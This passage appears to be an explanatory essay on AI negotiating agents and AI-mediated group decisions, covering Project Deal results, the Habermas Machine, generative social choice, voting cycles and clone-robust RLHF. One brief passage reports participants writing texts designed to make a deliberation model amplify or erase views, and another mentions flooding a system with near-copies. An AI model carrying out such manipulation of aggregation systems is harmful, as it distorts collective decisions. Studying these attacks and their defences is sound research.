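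Anthropic ran the market four times, though only one run counted. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. In these mixed runs, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

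The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four runs without telling them which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. The group was too small to show that people cannot tell the difference, since at least 20 would have had to choose Opus for a statistically significant result. But a few dollars on a used item is easy to miss, especially for someone who never sees the price a better agent would have got.

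Telling an agent to be aggressive made no clear difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got higher prices, but mainly because they had asked for more in the first place. This seems to conflict with Liang and Xu's finding that patience settings matter more than anything else they varied. One difference is that their agents received exact numbers for both sides' patience and had reason to rely on them. In an ordinary market, a buyer need not believe a seller who claims to be in no hurry.

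Some agents made mistakes because they knew too little about the people they represented. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. A ten-minute interview leaves out most of what a person wants, and a trade that is efficient for the preferences an agent has recorded can still be bad for its owner if those preferences are wrong. Agents can also ignore what they know. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a simulated buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent talked the seller down from about $1,000 and then bought the phone for $900.

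Project Deal was a friendly market among colleagues who had volunteered and were spending money their employer had given them. Even so, 46% said they would pay for such a service. Many of the items would probably have stayed in a closet otherwise, so the agents created some joint gain just by making it easy to trade.

### Is a better agent a positional good?

A negotiating agent may become less valuable when the other side gets a better one. Liang and Xu tested OpenAI's flagship and mid-tier models in every combination, so their results can be used to check this. The table shows the buyer's and seller's shares of the profit.

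| Buyer, seller | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 42%, 58% | 35%, 65% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 52%, 48% | 38%, 62% |

Each side gets a larger share of the joint profit by upgrading, whichever model the other side uses. But if both upgrade, the buyer's share falls from 42% to 38%. The joint profit grows from roughly 94% of the best possible to 98%, but by my calculation the buyer still drops from about 39 points out of a possible 100 to 37, while the seller rises from about 55 to 61. The buyer's loss is small and could be chance. Still, most of what a buyer gains by upgrading alone disappears once the seller also upgrades, and the buyer then has to keep paying for the better model to avoid falling to a 35% share.

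Project Deal's results weakly suggest the same thing. The all-Opus run that counted produced 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of about 199 in the other three runs, two of which included Haiku. If Opus agents had been creating extra deals, an all-Opus market should have produced more. They may instead have taken deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made, although four runs are too few to be sure.

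Having a weaker agent costs people more in some markets than in others. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in simulated retail negotiations, much less than the gap in Project Deal. New products have well-known prices, so a clever agent has less room to negotiate over them than over a used bike. People who can't tell that their agent is weak have no reason to join a race to upgrade, so they save money on models but keep getting worse prices.

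When a contract has many terms, the benefit of a better agent comes much less at the other side's expense. Liu and colleagues scored each side's result out of 100, with credit for reaching a deal, gaining from it and finishing quickly. When both sides used InternVL3-38B, the weakest of their five models, buyers averaged 21.8 and sellers 23.3. When both used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, buyers averaged 45.6 and sellers 37.8. Upgrading both agents left both sides better off because the stronger model found joint gains that the weaker one missed.

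## AI systems that combine many people's preferences

A contract needs agreement from only two agents, but a town must choose one school policy for thousands of people, usually by voting on a short list written beforehand. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, voters could choose only between staying in the European Union and leaving it. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) points out that an intermediate option might have had much more support.

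Language models can change preference aggregation by writing proposals that were not on anyone's list and by predicting, from a person's own words, how that person would judge a proposal they have never seen. The predictions make the extra proposals usable, because few people would read and rank thousands of them.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system of this kind and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it handles a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

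1. About five people each write a short paragraph giving their opinion, without seeing what the others write.
2. One language model drafts many "group statements" that try to express common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. The group members rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
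6. Everyone writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, the group ranks those too, and each person finally chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus, but they were not professionals. They also wrote shorter statements, although participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. In the main experiments, which had no human mediators, people chose the revised statement over the original about two-thirds of the time.

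Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues found that the gap between the percentages of members on either side of a question grew by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides can widen the gap by 40 points (from 3–2 to 4–1, for example), so the average change amounts to roughly one person switching in every five discussions. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. But groups did converge in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, human or machine, who consults each person privately.

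The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. In an analysis of the wording, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Views moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For instance, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not move.

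All of this concerns agreement on a text, which is easier to reach than agreement on a policy. Both villages on the river might endorse a statement that the water should support everyone who lives beside it, and still disagree about the dam. The machine greatly expands the set of statements people can endorse, but not the set of things they can do. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement.

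*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because he did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. The machine also does nothing to inform people, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, so a group with mistaken beliefs may get a well-written statement that repeats them.

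Another problem is that people who are sceptical of AI may not take part, and any common ground would then be that of the people who trust it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reviews a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that participants can also write texts designed to make a model amplify one view or erase another, and that a combination of defences made such attacks much less effective.

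The machine's developers reconsider some of its design in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They report that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, and they discuss the choice of voting rule. An earlier version of the system used predicted strengths of preference, which it could add up, like the utilitarian rule in bargaining, or use to consider only the least satisfied person. Both methods require comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's, and both reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid these problems, but they give someone who would lose their home under a proposal no more influence than someone who finds it mildly annoying.

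### A slate instead of a single statement

When people disagree deeply, a single statement has to be vague or leave somebody out. Fish and colleagues therefore look for a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents each group in proportion to its size. If 100 people share a slate of five statements, every group of 20 like-minded people is entitled to one of them.

Their procedure uses a language model for two jobs. It predicts how well a given statement would capture a given person's view, and it writes the statement that would best satisfy a group of a given size. For 100 people and five statements, the steps are:

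1. Find a statement and 20 people such that the least satisfied of the 20 likes it as much as possible.
2. Add the statement to the slate and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on.

Fish and colleagues prove that if the model does both jobs perfectly, the slate has a property they call balanced justified representation. For example, if 20 people would all rate some missing statement "excellent" or better, at least one of them must already be matched with a statement they rate that highly. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not just those on a preset list, but it is fairly weak because the other 19 people may be matched with statements they rate much lower.

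A national version would involve more text than a model can read at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if opinions could take any form, no practical procedure could keep the guarantee while reading only a small part of the population at a time. If opinions have some structure, such as varying mainly along a few dimensions, random samples are enough, and their size doesn't need to grow with the population.

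The researchers tried the procedure on abortion. In August 2024, 100 US residents described their views in detail, and the system produced five statements. Three were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one to maximise the average rating. Of this second group, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

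A much simpler method did nearly as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked it for five statements at once, 78 people gave one of those top two ratings, so most of the success seems to come from allowing five statements instead of one. The more elaborate procedure came closer to proportional representation. The largest group with a shared complaint against its slate had 5 members, compared with 9 for the simpler method's slate. A group of 20 would be needed to violate the guarantee.

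Real models make errors, and a follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), calculates how much harm these can do. Suppose the model can misjudge a person's rating by up to β levels, and the statements it writes can fall short of the best possible by up to δ levels. A group that deserves a statement can then be up to 2β + δ levels worse off than it should be. If both errors are one level, that is three levels, or half of a six-level scale. The paper proves that no procedure can guarantee a smaller loss, although the slates in its simulations did much better than this worst case.

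They also built a version that needs only short, unstructured texts, and tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 6, its slates averaged between 3.4 and 3.9, while slates that GPT-4o wrote in one go averaged between 2.8 and 3.1. But GPT-4o also did the scoring, and no reviewer or resident saw a slate. The researchers used one set of instructions to predict opinions when building the slates and another when scoring them. The two sets of predictions agreed only weakly, so at least one must often have been wrong about what people thought.

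A slate shows people where they disagree. If they need a single abortion law, somebody still has to choose it.

### What happens to majority voting when every option is allowed

Alice, Bob and Carol have $90 to share and decide by majority vote. If they can choose only between an equal split and nothing, the equal split wins 3–0. Now suppose they can propose any division, including ones that leave some money unspent, and each person votes for whichever of two options gives them more.

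| Current division (Alice, Bob, Carol) | Proposal | Who votes for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 45, 45, 0 | Alice and Bob |
| 45, 45, 0 | 88, 0, 2 | Alice and Carol |
| 88, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | Bob and Carol |
| 0, 1, 3 | 30, 30, 30 | Everyone |

In three majority votes, the group moves from an equal split to an outcome that is worse for everyone, and a fourth vote returns them to the equal split. A majority can overturn any division, because at least one person always has some money and the other two can vote to take it and share it. Multiplying every sum by 1,000 would not change any vote, so abundance does not help.

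The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a general version in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976). His theorem applies under these conditions:

- The options are points in a space with at least two dimensions, such as the height of a dam and the level of a tax.
- There are at least three voters, and each has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it.
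- Voters compare two options at a time, and each votes for the one they prefer.
- No option can hold its own against every other option in a majority vote.

Some series of majority votes then leads from any option to any other, however far it is from what anyone wants. (The $90 example shows similar behaviour, although its voters care about money instead of distance from an ideal point.)

The last condition usually holds when there are two or more dimensions. With one dimension and an odd number of voters, the middle voter's ideal point beats every other option. With two, an unbeatable option exists only if the voters' ideal points are unusually balanced, such as when one voter is in the centre and the others are in pairs on exactly opposite sides. Adding a second issue can therefore make a conflict easier or harder to resolve, depending on the decision rule. It let the two villages find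 a trade that both preferred, because each could refuse anything worse. Under majority rule, it also gives two people new ways to gain at the expense of a third.

Most committees limit amendments, and Alice might reject the first proposal in the table if she could see where it would lead, so McKelvey's theorem does not predict that real committees will move from proposal to proposal forever. It does imply that when majority preferences form a cycle, the result depends on who controls the proposals. Suppose an AI system is considering three divisions of the $90: (60, 30, 0), (0, 60, 30) and (30, 0, 60). The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each time by 2–1. The system can decide who gets $60 by leaving out one of the three.

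The Habermas Machine's voting rule can pick a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle, but it can only choose from the drafts the first model has written. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) argues that when a method relies on a model to write good candidates, the model shapes the range of solutions. It proposes applying fairness while the statement is being written, for example by choosing words so that the least satisfied person is as satisfied as possible with the finished statement. The model would still have to predict that person's views correctly.

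More options can also give voters a reason to lie. When a majority chooses between two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. But suppose 45 people want A, 35 want B, and 20 want C but prefer B to A. If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins. If C's supporters vote for B instead, B wins by 55 to 45. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) cites the general result, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. When at least three options can win, every voting rule that doesn't use chance or let one voter always decide the outcome will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting their preferences.

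### Options that are nearly the same

A language model can produce 50 versions of one proposal that differ by a word or two. These versions add almost nothing to the option space, but they can change which option wins.

Suppose 60 people prefer A to B, and 40 prefer B to A. If someone adds a near-copy of A and each person votes for one option, A's supporters might split 31 to 29, so that B wins with 40. Under other rules, a copy helps the original. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. With only A and B on the ballot, A wins by 60 points to 40. Now add a near-copy of B that everyone ranks just below B:

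| | Points from A's 60 supporters | Points from B's 40 supporters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Near-copy of B | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B now wins, though nobody has changed their mind. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding copies of an option cannot change the result in this way. Tessler and colleagues chose such a rule for the Habermas Machine, which is sensible because the system writes many similar drafts.

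The same problem arises when companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a program uses their choices to learn a score for each answer. The company then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when people disagree, the usual method of learning these scores works like a Borda count. The scores can therefore depend on how many versions of an answer are in the data.

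*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a method meant to keep scores nearly unchanged when someone adds an answer very similar to an existing one. It gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours in the data. This protects against accidental repetition and deliberate flooding, but it needs a good measure of similarity. Changing one word can produce a near-copy, as when a synonym replaces an adjective, or a different proposal, as when "must" replaces "may".

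### Letting personal agents bargain

A system could give each person an AI agent and let the agents make deals, instead of predicting votes. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK research agency ARIA, envisions agents as people's "faithful representatives", which find partners, negotiate and check that others keep their promises. The Habermas Machine speeds up mediation, but participants still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) also uses AI representatives, which take part in deliberation on people's behalf.

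Krier, who works at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, makes the most ambitious case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He argues that governments impose blunt rules mainly because millions of people cannot easily negotiate with one another, and that AI agents could remove this obstacle. A family whose child has asthma could have their agent ask a high price for letting diesel trucks use their street, and a truck's agent would compare that price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour had to get to hospital quickly, everyone's agents could drop their prices to clear the way.

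Low transaction costs are only one of the conditions that Coase's argument needs, and Krier recognizes several of the others. Courts would still have to enforce the deals, and someone would have to decide whether the truck driver starts with a right to drive past or the family starts with a right to clean air. That decision affects who ends up richer, and it can also affect how polluted the air gets, because a poor farmer may accept very little money to allow pollution if he needs the cash. Krier would start from existing law and let democratic politics change it.

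Agents would also have reasons to misreport. The agent of a family without asthma could ask the same high price. For groups, Krier proposes a bargaining club. If a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, every homeowner privately states the least they would accept, and software turns the answers into one offer at a common price. He argues that homeowners then do best by answering honestly, because overstating can only make the deal fail.

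Suppose ten homeowners would accept $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000 to allow a project. If all of them must agree and all receive the same price, the highest answer sets the price. If the developer would pay up to $120,000 in total, the homeowner who needs $10,000 could claim to need $12,000 and get it. Even when everyone is honest, a worthwhile project can fail. If the developer would pay only $80,000, the project is worth more than the $55,000 of harm it does, but paying each homeowner $10,000 would cost $100,000, so nothing gets built.

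Faster agents cannot remove this difficulty. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Krier also suggests a recurring tax on the prices people claim, to make exaggeration expensive. But a family that truly would not leave its home for less than $1 million would pay the same tax as a family that named that price as a bluff.

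Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more cautious about the benefits. They expect agents to make more market designs workable, as well as more deals. One example is deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching workers with employers. Workers apply to their favourite employers first, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants so far. In the final matching, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got, and workers have no reason to lie about their rankings. The procedure needs long rankings that few people would bother to write, but an agent could produce one from a paragraph about what its owner wants.

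Shahidi and colleagues also explain why everyone could be worse off if everyone adopted agents. Agents can send applications with almost no effort, so employers may receive far more than they can read. A seller that learns exactly what a buyer wants can also charge that buyer more, so an agent acting in its owner's interest will sometimes hide the owner's preferences, which makes it harder to combine people's preferences well. They conclude that the effect on overall welfare is an open empirical question.

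Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, address inequality more directly by suggesting that every user's agent get the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair auction is that nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover money than their own. Suppose two people's agents each have 100 units to spend on a holiday room. One buys a room by the beach for 60, and the other buys a room by the station for 40. The auction passes if the first person values the beach room at least 20 units more than the station room and the second values it at most 20 units more.

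Tomašev and colleagues concede that even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or make better use of what it buys, much as the stronger model got better prices in Project Deal. They also note that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or do not want one. The test works only for things people can have separately. Everyone in a given place lives under the same abortion law, so no one there can envy another person's share of it.

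*AI Mediators* (2026) argues that someone should mediate the design of the agents themselves, because otherwise each owner will choose an agent that serves only that owner. The mediator then needs its own view of which outcomes are good for society.

### Where bargaining starts and who may lose

Any system that looks for agreements has to assume what happens if the parties don't reach one. The present situation is a natural choice for this disagreement point because people can observe it and nobody has to give anything up. But using it protects whoever is doing well now and gives every participant a veto. In O'Neill's model of random options, ten parties with independent tastes could expect less than one proposal in 1,000 to be better for all of them, so a system for a whole city might never find a proposal that everyone prefers.

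Equal shares, as in Tomašev and colleagues' auction, avoid favouring people who are already rich, but they give those people a reason to stay out, so someone would have to compel them to join. A system could instead estimate what each side would get if talks failed. This estimate is probably the best guide to which deals will last, but using it rewards the upstream village for learning to build a harmful dam. Fixing the disagreement point at a past date would remove that reward, but it would also ignore every later change, including the fair ones.

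Designers must also decide whether anyone may lose because the system has found more options. When the ballot offered only an equal split or nothing, Carol got $30. If an AI system adds (45, 45, 0) and the group votes again, she gets nothing, so she would have had good reason to oppose using the system. One safeguard is to vote on the original list first, then adopt a new proposal only if everyone prefers it to the winner, so that Carol can only gain from the AI's work.

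This safeguard has the same weakness as other strict forms of monotonicity. On the upgraded server, it would leave Alice and Bob at 4 tasks each unless they could also trade money. It would also make the original list more valuable, so people would fight harder over what goes on it. In a large population, the designers would have to replace unanimity with something weaker, such as a very large majority plus compensation for the rest, so some people would still lose.

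### Who proposes and who is left out

If only the organizers can make proposals, they can steer the result by leaving options out. Letting a model write the proposals reduces the organizers' power but gives some of it to the model and the company that trained it. Participants could make proposals too, but they might flood the system with near-copies or texts designed to manipulate it.

Fish and colleagues suggest a check that combines these sources. After the model produces a slate, people vote on it alongside statements written by other participants. The slate stands only if none of those statements reveals a large group that the slate has neglected. People then don't have to trust the model's predictions about them, but they do have to spend time voting. A similar check could work for policies if any participant could enter a proposal against the model's winner. A voting rule with independence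 of clones would stop copies of a proposal from deciding the vote.

A procedure can satisfy everyone who takes part and still harm others. Suppose five residents agree on a plan that gives each of them 2 points but takes 15 from a sixth person. A system that consults only the five would report complete agreement. Krier's market lets outsiders negotiate if they have agents. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make an offer to everyone who would lose access. Krier suggests that governments could provide basic agents for people who can't afford them.

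Future generations and animals cannot instruct an agent, so someone would have to speak for them, and whoever chose the spokesperson would gain influence over the result. Giving every affected person a veto would offer stronger protection but bring back the holdouts. The system could instead estimate the harm to outsiders and subtract it from the gains. This would reject the residents' plan, since the gain of 10 is less than the harm of 15, but it requires comparing different people's gains and losses, which rankings were meant to avoid.

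### Rank, spite and things not for sale

It is also unclear whether a system should count people's preferences about how well others do. Someone near the middle of the Harvard sample loses a third as much satisfaction when other people's incomes double as they gain when their own doubles. If everyone else's income doubled, this person would need 26% more income to feel no worse off. A system that promised to leave nobody worse off would have to pay them or block the growth.

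The game theorist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that social decisions should exclude preferences such as envy and malice. Otherwise, people could demand compensation when others succeed, and the most spiteful could demand the most. But an AI system cannot easily tell who is spiteful, since a neighbour who resents someone's bigger house can say that it spoils the view. Excluding all concern about rank would also ignore a real loss, since the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians widened when incomes became easy to compare.

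One way to respect both concerns is to consider rank when setting general rules, such as a tax on strongly positional goods, but not let anyone demand payment for a particular person's success. This would give people some relief from wasteful contests without letting them profit from their envy.

Some values may not belong in a market. Krier would have the state prohibit actions that risk catastrophe, such as making a dangerous pathogen, whatever anyone would pay. For community matters such as a neighbourhood's character, he suggests that agents could switch from bargaining with money to a vote in which everyone counts equally. The choice of method can decide the outcome. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want to keep a park but would each give it up for $100, and a developer would pay $10,000 for the land. The residents would vote 60 to 40 to keep the park. In a market where the residents own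 it and the other 40 ask for nothing, the developer could buy it for $6,000.

If some of the 60 hold the park sacred, even making the offer could do damage. Absolutists among the Israelis and Palestinians became angrier when offered payment, and a network of agents could send thousands of such offers before anyone noticed the effect. People could tell their agents in advance which things are not for sale. But if declaring something not for sale gave them a veto, people who only wanted a better price would do it too.

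The system could limit such declarations to offers about a person's own conduct and property, and leave everything else to votes and constitutional rights. That would work for a family that will not sell its home, but it would do little for the abortion dispute, where one side's sacred value concerns what other people do.

In conflicts like these, a system that can write new proposals might do better to suggest acknowledgements and apologies than money. It would still have to predict how the absolutists on both sides would react.
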